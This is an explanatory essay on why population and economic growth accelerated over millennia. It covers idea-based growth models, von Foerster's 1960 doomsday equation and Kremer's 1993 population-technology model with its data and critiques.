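# Why economic growth accelerated for centuries, and why early growth models predicted too much acceleration

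## The record of accelerating growth and the concepts needed to explain it

Economic growth is an increase in what an economy produces. Economists measure production by gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services a country or the world produces in a year. GDP divided by population is income per person, the usual measure of living standards.

For most of history, population and output grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Growth accelerated over thousands of years, and did so sharply after about 1800. In the richest countries, however, income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate since the late nineteenth century. Economists have struggled to explain both facts with one theory. The natural explanation for the acceleration is that people have ideas, ideas let the economy support more people, and more people have more ideas. But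 this feedback should have kept growth accelerating through the twentieth century, when the world had more people and far more scientists than ever before, and that did not happen in the leading economies.

### The two facts

A growth rate is the proportional change in a quantity per year. A quantity with a constant growth rate grows exponentially. It increases by a larger amount each year but always takes the same time to double, roughly 70 years divided by the rate in percent. The doubling time is 35 years at 2 percent a year and about 1,700 years at 0.04 percent. Growth accelerates when the rate itself rises, which shortens the doubling time. World population growth accelerated for a very long time. According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), the population took nearly seven centuries to double from 250 million in the early ninth century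 to 500 million in the sixteenth, but only 37 years, from 1950 to 1987, to double from 2.5 billion to 5 billion.

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six regularities that a theory of growth should explain, most of them about things that stay constant or grow at a sustained rate. Jones and Romer (2010) drew up a new list in *The New Kaldor Facts*. Its second item is acceleration, the rise over thousands of years in the growth rates of both population and GDP per person from almost zero. They note that population grew by 0.016 percent a year between 25,000 BC and AD 1, enough to raise it from 3.3 million to 170 million. In recent decades it has grown about a hundred times faster.

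The table below gives average growth rates in percent a year. The world population and output columns are based on De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which takes its population figures from Michael Kremer's 1993 compilation. The income per person columns are based on Bolt and van Zanden's figures from the Maddison Project, an international effort to reconstruct past GDP. The sources value past output differently, so the columns do not add up exactly.

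| Period | World population | World output | World income per person | US income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.09 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 1500 to 1800 | 0.25 | 0.37 | – | – |
| 1800 to 1900 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 (from 1820) | 1.4 (from 1820) |
| 1900 to 1950 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 1950 to 2000 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

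The population column deserves more trust than the output column. Nearly all long-run population estimates are close together, although De Long warns that this agreement does not make them right. For his output figures before 1820, he inferred income per person from population growth. He observed that between 1820 and the Second World War population grew faster when income per person was higher, and he assumed that the same relation held earlier. The reasoning is Malthusian. In a Malthusian economy, better technology leads to more people and not to lastingly higher income per person. Because he derived income from population growth, using his income figures to show that the two accelerated together is circular. But the acceleration of total output does not depend on this inference. If income per person was flat before 1500, an alternative De Long also reports, output grew as fast as population,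 and population growth was rising.

Newer work has improved the record, but it is still uncertain. The Maddison Project's 2023 edition contains close to 2,800 observations for the preindustrial period, against 158 before 1820 in Angus Maddison's original dataset, according to documentation reproduced in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*. Researchers inferred many of the 2,800 from wages and the size of cities, because no country had official statistics covering all of GDP before 1900. For world GDP, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* joins World Bank figures from 1990 onward to growth rates from the Maddison Project back to 1820, and to Maddison's own estimates for the eighteen centuries before that.

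The falling price of light is evidence of acceleration that doesn't depend on population counts. The economist William Nordhaus estimated the real price of light, and Jones and Romer calculate how fast it fell. From 38,000 BC to 1750 BC, it fell by about 17 percent in total as people moved from animal and vegetable fat to sesame oil. Candles and whale oil reduced it by a further 87 percent by the early 1800s, or 0.06 percent a year. It then fell by 2.3 percent a year in the nineteenth century and by 6.3 percent a year in the twentieth. Light is only one product, and progress in it was unusually fast, but in this case a series of inventions plainly caused the acceleration.

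Growth accelerated unevenly. In De Long's table, world population is slightly lower in 1400 than in 1200 and barely changes between 200 and 500. In the estimates that Bolt and van Zanden use, income per person in China fell by about a third during the eighteenth century. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) describes pockets of growth before 1820 and a world economy that began to accelerate only afterwards, with average income rising by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020. Growth in income per person therefore looks more like a late turn upward than a steady acceleration, while population growth looks more gradual, and a good theory has to allow for that difference.

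Population growth has also stopped accelerating. It peaked at 2.3 percent a year in 1963 and has since fallen to 0.9 percent, according to Our World in Data. Its *Population Growth* includes a United Nations projection that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084.

The second fact is that growth has been relatively steady at the frontier, the economies with the highest productivity, which cannot grow by copying others. For more than a century the frontier has mostly been the United States. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, reports that US GDP per person has grown at a relatively steady 2 percent a year for about 150 years. His earlier survey, *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004), gave 1.8 percent since 1870 and noted that a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the data closely, apart from the Great Depression and the recovery after the Second World War. Bolt and van Zanden's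 estimates of $4,803 in 1870 and $53,015 in 2016, at 2011 prices, imply about 1.7 percent.

Part of the gap arose when Bolt and van Zanden altered the US series between 1908 and 1950 to fit new evidence that Americans were 26 percent richer than the British in 1907–09. This raised American income in the earlier years and so lowered measured growth afterwards. The documentation of the 2023 edition, however, describes the British series as the one they altered, which is a reason to treat the 1.3 percent for 1900 to 1950 with some caution. Growth varied between periods in all of these series. Bolt and van Zanden's figures give 2.2 percent for the second half of the twentieth century and 0.9 percent from 2000 to 2016. "Steady" means that the rate has shown no strong upward trend over a century and a half, and from 1995 economists tested their models against this.

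### Why ideas differ from other goods

Most goods are rival. While one carpenter is using a tape measure, another cannot use it. An idea is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Jones and Romer give the example of building a triangle with sides in the proportions three, four and five to get a right angle, which every carpenter in the world can do simultaneously. A carpenter's own knowledge of the trick, however, consists of connections between neurons in one person's head, and that person can work on only one house at a time. Economists call such skills human capital and count them among the rival inputs.

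Because ideas are nonrival, production has increasing returns to rival inputs and ideas taken together. Suppose a firm wants to double its output of computer chips. It can build a second, identical factory, fill it with the same machines and materials, and hire equally capable workers. It does not have to invent the chip again, because both factories can use the existing design. (It may need another copy of the blueprint, but the copy is a rival input.) Doubling all the rival inputs therefore doubles output, a property economists call constant returns to scale. If the firm also gets a better design, output more than doubles.

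In symbols, a common way of writing this is

Y = A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A is an index of the stock of ideas, K is machines and buildings, L is labour, and α is capital's share of income. Since the exponents on K and L add up to 1, doubling both doubles Y. The exponent σ measures how much ideas help. With σ = 0.5, doubling A alone multiplies output by 1.41, and doubling people, machines and ideas together multiplies it by 2.83.

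Ideas affect income per person differently from machines because they do not have to be divided among workers. In his 2019 essay, Jones compares an extra computer, which makes one worker more productive, with the code for the first spreadsheet, which could make any number of workers more productive. More machines raise average income only if the number per worker rises, whereas more ideas raise it regardless of the size of the population. A larger population can also be expected to find more ideas.

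Population growth also has an offsetting effect, which Thomas Malthus made famous. Land and natural resources are rival and limited, so with a fixed set of ideas, each additional person leaves less for everyone else and lowers average income. Jones and Romer accept this but argue that the gain from additional ideas has been far larger in the long run. As evidence, they cite the crowding of people into cities, the continuing expansion of trade, and the rise of incomes along with population. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, since better institutions and more schooling could also have raised incomes over the same period.

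### The idea production function

If ideas drive growth, the next question is what produces ideas. Research-based theories of growth answer with an equation known as the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

The left-hand side is the amount of new knowledge per year. On the right, R is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much discoveries increase when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. At 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises discoveries by only 41 percent.

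The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new discovery. It is higher if past discoveries make researchers more productive, as calculus did for physicists, and lower if researchers make the easiest discoveries first, leaving harder ones for later. If these two effects cancel exactly, φ is 0 and a researcher adds the same amount to knowledge each year, however much is already known.

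If the amount of new knowledge per year is constant, however, the growth rate falls, because the stock of knowledge keeps getting bigger. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ × R^λ × A^(φ−1). For a given R, this rate rises as knowledge accumulates if φ is above 1, stays constant if φ equals 1, and falls if φ is below 1. When φ is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge helps researchers, but not enough to keep growth from slowing.

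For example, suppose the number of researchers stays constant, A starts at 1, and knowledge initially grows by 2 percent a year. The equation becomes dA/dt = 0.02 × A^φ, where t is the number of years. Its solution is A = (1 + 0.01t)² when φ is 0.5, A = e^(0.02t) when φ is 1, and A = 1/(1 − 0.01t)² when φ is 1.5. The table gives the level of A, with its growth rate at that moment in brackets.

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
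|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 50 | 2.25 (1.3%) | 2.7 (2%) | 4 (4%) |
| 90 | 3.6 (1.05%) | 6.0 (2%) | 100 (20%) |
| 100 | 4 (1%) | 7.4 (2%) | infinite |

With φ = 0.5, knowledge quadruples in a century, but its growth rate halves and keeps falling towards zero. With φ = 1, growth is exponential and stays at 2 percent forever. With φ = 1.5, growth is hyperbolic, so the growth rate rises as knowledge accumulates. The first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each doubling takes about 30 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into a hundred years, which mathematicians call a finite-time blow-up. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of the same family to world population.

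No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before the blow-up date. Jones and Romer make this point about population, which cannot grow infinitely fast because human fertility has a biological limit. The date is also very sensitive to φ. With the same initial growth rate of 2 percent, a φ of 1.1 puts the blow-up 500 years away instead of 100.

Setting φ slightly below 1 changes growth less visibly than setting it slightly above 1. At φ = 0.95, A reaches 6.7 after a century and is still growing by 1.8 percent a year, which is barely distinguishable from the exponential case. Jones observes in his 2004 survey that the economics of 0.95 and of 1 cannot be very different, even though growth eventually dies out at 0.95 and never does at 1.

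The cases above assumed a fixed number of researchers. Growth is faster in each case if that number rises. If φ is below 1, the additional researchers make up for the growing difficulty of discovery, and growth can continue indefinitely instead of fading. In the example with φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a research force that grows by 1 percent a year is just enough to hold the growth of knowledge at 2 percent. If φ equals 1, a fixed research force is enough for constant growth, so a growing one keeps raising the growth rate. With researchers again increasing by 1 percent a year, the rate rises from 2 percent to 5.4 percent after a century and to nearly 15 percent after two. Economists call this explosive growth because the rate rises without limit, although A remains finite at every date. If φ is above 1, a growing research force makes the blow-up happen sooner, after 69 years instead of 100 in the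 example.

### Strong and weak scale effects

Those results lead to a distinction between strong and weak scale effects, which much of the later argument depends on. A model has a strong scale effect if a larger population or research force permanently raises the growth rate of income per person. It has a weak scale effect if a larger population raises the level of income per person but not its long-run growth rate.

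With λ = 1, the effect of a single, permanent doubling of the number of researchers depends on φ. If φ = 1, growth of knowledge rises permanently, for example from 2 to 4 percent a year, and the gap between this economy and one without the extra researchers keeps widening. This is the strong effect. The weak effect occurs if φ = 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year both before and after the doubling. Growth of knowledge again jumps from 2 to 4 percent, but it then drifts back towards 2 percent as discoveries get harder. The weak effect can still be large, since knowledge in this example ends up permanently four times as high as it would have been without the doubling.

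The weak effect is hard to avoid in any theory based on ideas. With increasing returns, a larger economy gets more output from each unit of its rival inputs, so denying that size affects income at all comes close to denying that ideas are nonrival. The strong effect also requires assuming that φ is at least 1, which nonrivalry does not imply.

Jones and Romer estimate the size of the weak scale effect by asking how much income would rise if China's development doubled the number of researchers in the world. In the United States between 1960 and 1993, total factor productivity (output per unit of combined labour and capital, the usual measure of technology) grew by about 1 percent a year while the effective number of researchers grew by about 4 percent. If that ratio reflects the lasting effect of research, income per person is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power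 1/4, and doubling them raises income by about 20 percent. But official statistics may not count people who find ideas without being employed as researchers, and GDP leaves out gains such as longer lives. Allowing for both, Jones and Romer think the exponent could be as high as 1 or even 2, in which case income would double or quadruple. If the strong scale effect were true, even these figures would be too low, because the additional researchers would raise growth permanently.

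## 1960 to 1993: population growth as the cause of faster technological progress

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, three researchers in the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department published a formula in which world population becomes infinite late in 2026. The lead author, Heinz von Foerster, was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot 1960) starts from biologists' usual model of animal populations, in which animals compete for food and space, so the growth rate falls as their numbers rise and the population levels off.

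The authors argued that people might be different because they can communicate. Animals that cannot communicate have to compete with each other, whereas people can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might play that game better. In that case the growth rate would rise with the number of people, N:

growth rate of N = a × N^(1/k)

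Here a and k are constants, and if k is 1 the growth rate is proportional to population. The solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date, K is another constant, and t₀ is the date at which the denominator reaches zero and N becomes infinite.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. They obtained K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. Because k is so close to 1, each doubling of the population takes about half of the time left before t₀. From 1960, the next three doublings would take about 33, 17 and 8 years.

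The fraction 0.87 falls in mid-November. The exact day was a joke: 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). It is less clear how seriously von Foerster meant the rest. The subtitle of his paper made the date conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act before the planet's limits did it for them. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) draws on von Foerster's archive and finds a similar argument. Malthus expected famine, disease or war to stop population growth, but von Foerster thought people were too good at organising against those threats, so only a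 deliberate reduction in births would work. Von Foerster's paper proposes a "peoplo-stat" that would roughly halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to a little over two children.

The formula predicted population well for three decades and then failed completely. The table compares its predictions with the population figures from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and, for 2023, with the World Bank figure in Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

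| Year | Formula (millions) | Estimated population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 170 |
| 1500 | 360 | 425 |
| 1800 | 830 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,480 | 1,625 |
| 1960 | 2,790 | 3,019 |
| 1990 | 5,030 | 5,333 |
| 2023 | 46,900 | 8,062 |

Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, roughly halfway to the predicted date. But by the 1980s, population was growing more slowly than the formula requires. The required rate is about 1.5 percent a year in 1963, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 14 percent in 2020, while actual growth peaked at 2.3 percent in 1963 and had slowed to 1.8 percent by the 1980s. The total stayed ahead for some years longer only because it was already above the formula's figure. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does not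 allow for this, although von Foerster and his coauthors recommended it.

Yakovenko, a physicist, checked the equation against newer data. If population is hyperbolic with k equal to 1, its inverse, 1/N, falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the blow-up date. Yakovenko found such a line from 1700 to 2000, which would reach zero in 2030 if extended. After 2000, 1/N bends away from the line and is no longer on course to reach zero. Before about 1693, the data follow a much flatter curve that would not reach zero until 3130, and before 3000 BC growth was roughly exponential. So a single hyperbola does not describe the last two thousand years, and the date of 2026 mainly reflects the last three centuries.

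Yakovenko's own forecast is harder to accept. He replaces the blow-up with a symmetrical peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations projects a peak about two billion higher and half a century later. The symmetry comes from a technique physicists use to remove infinities, not from data on births. At the recent growth rate of 0.9 percent a year, world population, which was 8.06 billion in 2023, would have passed his maximum around the end of 2025.

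### Why more people might mean more technology

Economists had been working on more specific explanations than "coalitions" for two thousand years of acceleration. Kremer's account of them starts in 1960, the year of the doomsday paper, when Simon Kuznets argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Julian Simon developed the argument in books published in 1977 and 1981. Because inventions are nonrival, everybody can use what the additional inventors find. Kuznets also thought that each inventor becomes more productive in a larger population, because people in cities exchange ideas more intensively and can specialise more narrowly.

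In 1965, Ester Boserup emphasised need rather than the number of people. She argued that people adopt new technology when the population has become too large for the existing technology to support. In 1988, Ronald Lee combined her idea with Malthus's view that technology limits the size of the population. Together, the two effects make population growth accelerate.

Kremer kept the structure of Lee's model but rejected Boserup's view that hardship drives invention. If that view were right, rising incomes should have reduced the effort people put into inventing, yet over most of history income and the pace of technological change rose together. This objection is strong for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries but weaker for earlier times, when income per person hardly changed. Population size and population pressure then rose together, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

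### Kremer's model

Kremer's simplest model has three parts: how people produce output, how technology limits their number, and how their number affects invention. Output depends on technology, people and land:

Y = A × P^(1−ν) × T^ν

A is the level of technology, P is population, T is the amount of land, and ν (nu) is land's share of income. Land is fixed, so T can be set to 1. Dividing output by P then gives income per person, A × P^(−ν), which falls as population grows because each person has less land to work with. Kremer takes one-third as a generous value for ν. At that value, doubling the population with no change in technology lowers income per person by about 21 percent.

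The next assumption is Malthusian. Above a certain level of income, which we can call ȳ, population rises, and below it population falls. In the simple model population adjusts at once, so income per person always equals ȳ. Setting A × P^(−ν) equal to ȳ and solving for population gives

P = (A/ȳ)^(1/ν)

Population grows 1/ν times as fast as technology. If ν is one-third, population grows three times as fast as technology and is proportional to its cube, so doubling A lets the land support eight times as many people.

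Finally, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are. This is the idea production function with the whole population as researchers and with λ and φ both equal to 1:

dA/dt = δ × P × A

Dividing by A shows that technology grows at the rate δ × P. Since population grows 1/ν times as fast,

growth rate of P = (δ/ν) × P

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its size. This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1, now derived from assumptions about land, births and invention. If technology improved at a constant rate for reasons unconnected with population, population would grow exponentially, and its growth rate would not depend on its size.

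The equation applies to a whole area within which technology spreads, however slowly, so it does not imply that countries with more people grow faster. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions made by at least as many people.

To find the blow-up, write b for δ/ν, so that dP/dt = b × P². Starting from a population P₀, the solution after t years is

P = P₀ / (1 − b × P₀ × t)

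and it becomes infinite after 1/(b × P₀) years. A larger starting population or a larger b brings the date closer.

### What the population figures show

Kremer estimated b by dividing the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods. For each period, he compared the average growth rate of world population with the population at the start of the period. His population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 came mainly from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). He used Edward Deevey's estimates for earlier dates and mostly United Nations figures for later ones.

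In a straight-line fit, annual population growth rises by 0.524 percentage points for each additional billion people. The line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and differences in population account for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The table shows how the slope changes with the data and the method.

| Data and method | Periods | Slope (percentage points per billion people) | Standard error |
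|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, all periods equal | 37 | 0.524 | 0.026 |
| Main data, long periods count more | 37 | 0.504 | 0.037 |
| Since 200 BC, all periods equal | 27 | 0.537 | 0.033 |
| Since 200 BC, long periods count more | 27 | 0.548 | 0.038 |
| Since 200 BC, evenly spaced periods | 11 | 1.11 | 0.155 |
| Deevey's estimates | 10 | 0.522 | 0.030 |
| Clark's estimates | 18 | 0.497 | 0.058 |
| Durand's estimates | 5 | 0.816 | 0.062 |

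Giving more weight to long periods makes sense because the effects of wars and epidemics average out over them. With evenly spaced periods of about two centuries, the slope is twice as large. Kremer had expected an increase because population rises substantially over two hundred years and growth speeds up with it, but the regression uses only the population at the start of each period. Separate regressions for Europe, China and India also give positive slopes.

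With b at 0.524 percent per billion people and a 1950 population of 2.516 billion, the equation puts the blow-up 1/(b × P₀), or about 76 years, after 1950. That is 2026, the same year as in the doomsday paper. If the equation held exactly, every starting year would give the same date, but the dates differ widely.

| Starting year | Population (millions) | Years to blow-up | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
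| 10,000 BC | 4 | 47,700 | about AD 37,700 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 1,120 | about 1120 |
| 1000 | 265 | 720 | about 1720 |
| 1500 | 425 | 449 | about 1949 |
| 1800 | 900 | 212 | about 2012 |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 76 | about 2026 |

Someone applying the equation to the Roman Empire would have expected infinite population in the Middle Ages. The last few observations mostly determine the slope of the fitted line. Before 1500, every population in the data lies between zero and 0.43 billion, while in the twentieth century it rises from 1.6 billion to more than 5 billion, so a line that fits the modern points has to pass near the cluster of ancient ones.

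To match Kremer's figures, b would have to be 2.4 percent per billion between 10,000 BC and AD 1, 0.25 between AD 1 and 1600, 0.41 between 1600 and 1950, and 0.53 between 1950 and 1990. Over the last three eras, growth accelerated more than the model implies. In the first, growth was much faster than the model predicts for so few people. Kremer noticed signs of a break around 200 BC and suggested that the settlement of new land, or biological evolution, might have added to early growth. He also found a break at 1800 when he left out the data after 1960, and thought that people might have become better at research around the time of the Industrial Revolution.

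In Kremer's data, population growth accelerated well before the industrial era. Population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent from then until AD 1, and by 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600. When he gave long periods more weight, the relation between population size and growth was statistically significant at every date after 4000 BC. When he weighted all periods equally, it lost significance by conventional standards during the decline of Rome, after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and again in the early seventeenth century, when the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty coincided. In the preindustrial data alone, the relation is therefore much looser than the 92 percent suggests.

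### Acceleration without φ equal to 1

The simple model assumes that λ and φ are both 1. Kremer relaxed this by borrowing a more general research equation from Charles Jones, the idea production function with λ and φ free to vary. Technology then grows at the rate δ × P^λ × A^(φ−1). In a Malthusian economy A is proportional to P^ν, and substituting this for A gives

growth rate of P is proportional to P^(λ − ν(1 − φ))

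Whenever the exponent is above zero, growth accelerates and there is a finite-time blow-up. This condition is much weaker than the one for a fixed number of researchers, which requires φ to exceed 1. Suppose λ is 1, φ is 0 and land's share is one-third. With a fixed population, technology's growth rate would fall toward zero. In the Malthusian economy, the exponent is 2/3, so growth accelerates. Better technology feeds more people, some of whom invent things, and this feedback more than offsets the slowdown. If land's share is only 0.1, which Kremer considers in a version with capital, the exponent is 0.9 and the result is hard to distinguish from the simple model.

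The speed-up of ancient population growth is therefore no evidence that φ is as high as 1. When Kremer gives long periods more weight, he estimates the exponent at 1.03 with data to 1980 and 1.22 with data to 1960. When he weights all periods equally, the estimates are 1.43 and 0.91, respectively. He warns that a wide range of values fits nearly as well.

An exponent near 1 is consistent with different combinations of λ and φ. At one extreme, population might have no effect on invention (λ = 0), and the exponent could still be 1 if φ were about 4, meaning that existing knowledge greatly sped up invention. Kremer rules this out with modern data. With φ at 4, doubling technology would multiply its growth rate by eight, but technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate. Any φ above 1 also implies that the growth rate rises ever faster. Growth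 of income per person rose from about 0.5 to 2 percent a year over the nineteenth century, but by no more than another 1.5 points over the twentieth. Kremer concludes that φ is at most 1. For the exponent to be about 1, λ must then be about 1 or higher, which means total invention must increase at least roughly in proportion to population.

Kremer also calculated specific values for φ and λ, at Robert Lucas's suggestion. If φ is below 1 and population grows steadily at rate n, technology eventually grows at λn/(1 − φ). Kremer took technology growth of 2 percent a year and population growth of 1 percent as typical of modern advanced economies, so λ must equal 2(1 − φ). The historical data require λ − (1 − φ)/3 to equal 1. Both conditions hold if φ is 2/5 and λ is 6/5.

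These values depend heavily on the inputs. If productivity grows 1 percent a year, the American rate that Jones and Romer use for 1960 to 1993, the same calculation gives φ = −1/2 and λ = 3/2. In both cases λ is above 1, meaning an extra inventor makes the others more productive, as Kuznets thought happened in cities. The two conditions cannot produce a λ below 1, which duplicated research implies.

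China and India had enormous populations but did little research in modern times, which seems to contradict the idea that larger populations speed up technological progress. Kremer replies that poor people may do less research. A sudden increase in population lowers income, which could reduce invention by more than the extra people add to it. This would require each person's chance of inventing something to rise faster than the cube of income if land's share is one-third, or faster than its seventh power in one version with capital. Over the very long run, population in the model grows because technology has improved, and income stays the same. The lack of research in some crowded countries is therefore compatible with population having a positive effect on technology over thousands of years.

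### Regions cut off by the sea

All the tests so far have the same weakness. Population and its growth rate both rose through history, so they would be correlated even if something else caused the acceleration. Kremer therefore looked at islands and continents that had developed separately after rising seas isolated them at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC.

If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have progressed faster. By 1500 they should have had better technology and denser populations, since better technology supports more people. Kremer gives the following figures, with areas here in square kilometres.

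| Region | Land area | Population around 1500 | People per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.69 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

Technology follows the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked mainland technologies such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this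 order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Britain and Japan were less completely isolated, since people kept arriving by sea. The sea separated Britain from the continent around 5500 BC, and Britain fell behind technologically. Immigrants brought agriculture around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Settlers from the mainland also brought much of Japan's more advanced technology.

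The odds of 1 in 24 overstate the evidence because they assume that, without an effect of population, every order would be equally likely. Larger land masses also contain more climates and more species of plants and animals that people might domesticate, and either could have produced the same order even if the number of inventors had no effect. Four or five cases are too few to separate these explanations. Tasmania may also have been more densely populated than Australia, although Kremer points out that more than half of Australia is desert while most of Tasmania has a favourable climate. The loss of tools in Tasmania does suggest that very small groups have trouble even keeping what they know. The simple model leaves this out because technology in it never declines.

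Kremer also tried to reproduce the densities with his equation. He assumed that every region began with the average world density of 10,000 BC, about 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose b to match the Old World in 1500. The equation then gives 0.031 for Tasmania and 0.034 for Australia, both close to the estimates. For the Americas it gives 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimate. The American figure rises to about 0.2 if the starting population is higher and sub-Saharan Africa is treated as a separate region.

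A bigger problem is that matching the Old World requires a b of 3.35 percent per billion people, more than six times the slope in the world regressions. With that value and 407 million people in 1500, the Old World's population in the model becomes infinite around 1573. The ranking of the regions fits the theory well, but the same value of b cannot fit both the regions and the later history of the world.

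### How reliable are the ancient figures?

Kremer's population data, which come from McEvedy and Jones, rest on weak evidence. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, concludes that for most countries the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones admitted that there was almost no evidence for Germany before the late Middle Ages and none for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they gave figures for both. Even for England and Wales, which have exceptionally good parish records, their numbers imply growth of 0.26 percent a year between 1650 and 1700, while later work found a slight decline.

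Random errors of this kind are not a serious problem for Kremer's result, because they should weaken the relation between population and growth rather than create it. If the estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year looks too fast, so a small population appears together with fast growth, the opposite of what the theory implies. Systematic errors are more serious, and Guinnane describes several. McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones, often gave neighbouring countries identical growth rates, and lowered their figure for AD 1 partly because the lower figure fitted an exponential curve better.

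Kremer had anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that filling gaps with exponential growth makes the data look more like the theory he was rejecting, in which growth does not depend on population. This is a good reply to the objection about exponential curves, but it doesn't address another problem that Guinnane identifies. Where records were missing, McEvedy and Jones often estimated a region's population from how many people its type of economy could support. Some of Kremer's data therefore rest on the same assumption as his model, that technology determines population.

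His check against other estimates is also weaker than it appears. Guinnane notes that McEvedy and Jones themselves say their world totals agree with earlier ones largely by construction. Where the sources disagree, the regression results barely change. Deevey put world population in 4000 BC at 86.5 million, twelve times McEvedy and Jones's figure of 7 million, and his numbers imply that growth then slowed sharply until AD 1. Yet his data give a slope of 0.522, almost identical to the 0.524 from the main data, so the slope can't contain much information about ancient history. In Durand's estimates, population hardly grew in the first thousand years AD, going from 300 to 310 million. Yakovenko's reanalysis is not an independent check, because his database for the years before 1800 draws on McEvedy and Jones.

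Kremer is right in one of his replies that early growth rates were certainly tiny, even though the errors in the early population estimates may be proportionally large. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 170 million in AD 1, growth averaged 0.037 percent a year. If there were really 1 million at the start, it averaged 0.05 percent, and if there were 10 million, 0.03 percent. No plausible revision brings the average near the 1 or 2 percent of the twentieth century. The data are good enough to show that growth accelerated enormously, but not that it rose in proportion to population.

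Causes other than population could also fit the data. Kremer reported that the calendar year explained almost nothing when he added it to the regression, but that an exponential function of the year, with a suitably chosen rate, could replace population entirely. He could name few economic variables that grew exponentially for so long, and he preferred a simple theory with a reason behind it to a series of historical accidents.

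Yakovenko offers a more concrete rival explanation, using equations with nearly the same form as Kremer's. Population growth depends on a stock of human achievements, which itself grows faster when there are more people. After 1700, he identifies this stock with the use of fossil fuels. His evidence is that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. This would happen whether fuel made population growth possible or a growing population burned more fuel. The two explanations also overlap, because people had to invent steam engines and mines to use the fuel. The sharp change that Yakovenko finds around 1693 counts against the idea that one unchanging process governed all of history, and later economists built models with separate eras. Kremer disliked such models because they classify most of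 history as stagnation, even though people invented the wheel, the plough and the compass during that time.

### How falling fertility ends the acceleration

In the simple model, population adjusts instantly to technology. This is a reasonable approximation when technology changes slowly, but not when it changes fast, because people can have only so many children. In Kremer's full model, population grows at a limited speed that depends on income. Growth rises with income at low incomes, since fewer people die, and falls with income above some level, because people have fewer children. He lists several possible reasons for having fewer children, including that higher wages mean parents give up more income when they spend time raising children, that parents invest more in education, and that women's earnings rise relative to men's.

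Income per person stays constant only if technology grows at exactly ν times the rate of population. As the number of inventors rises, technology improves faster, and population has to grow faster to keep pace. Population grows faster only if people are slightly better off than before, so income rises slowly during the long Malthusian era. In the historical record too, population growth rose gradually, while income turned upward late.

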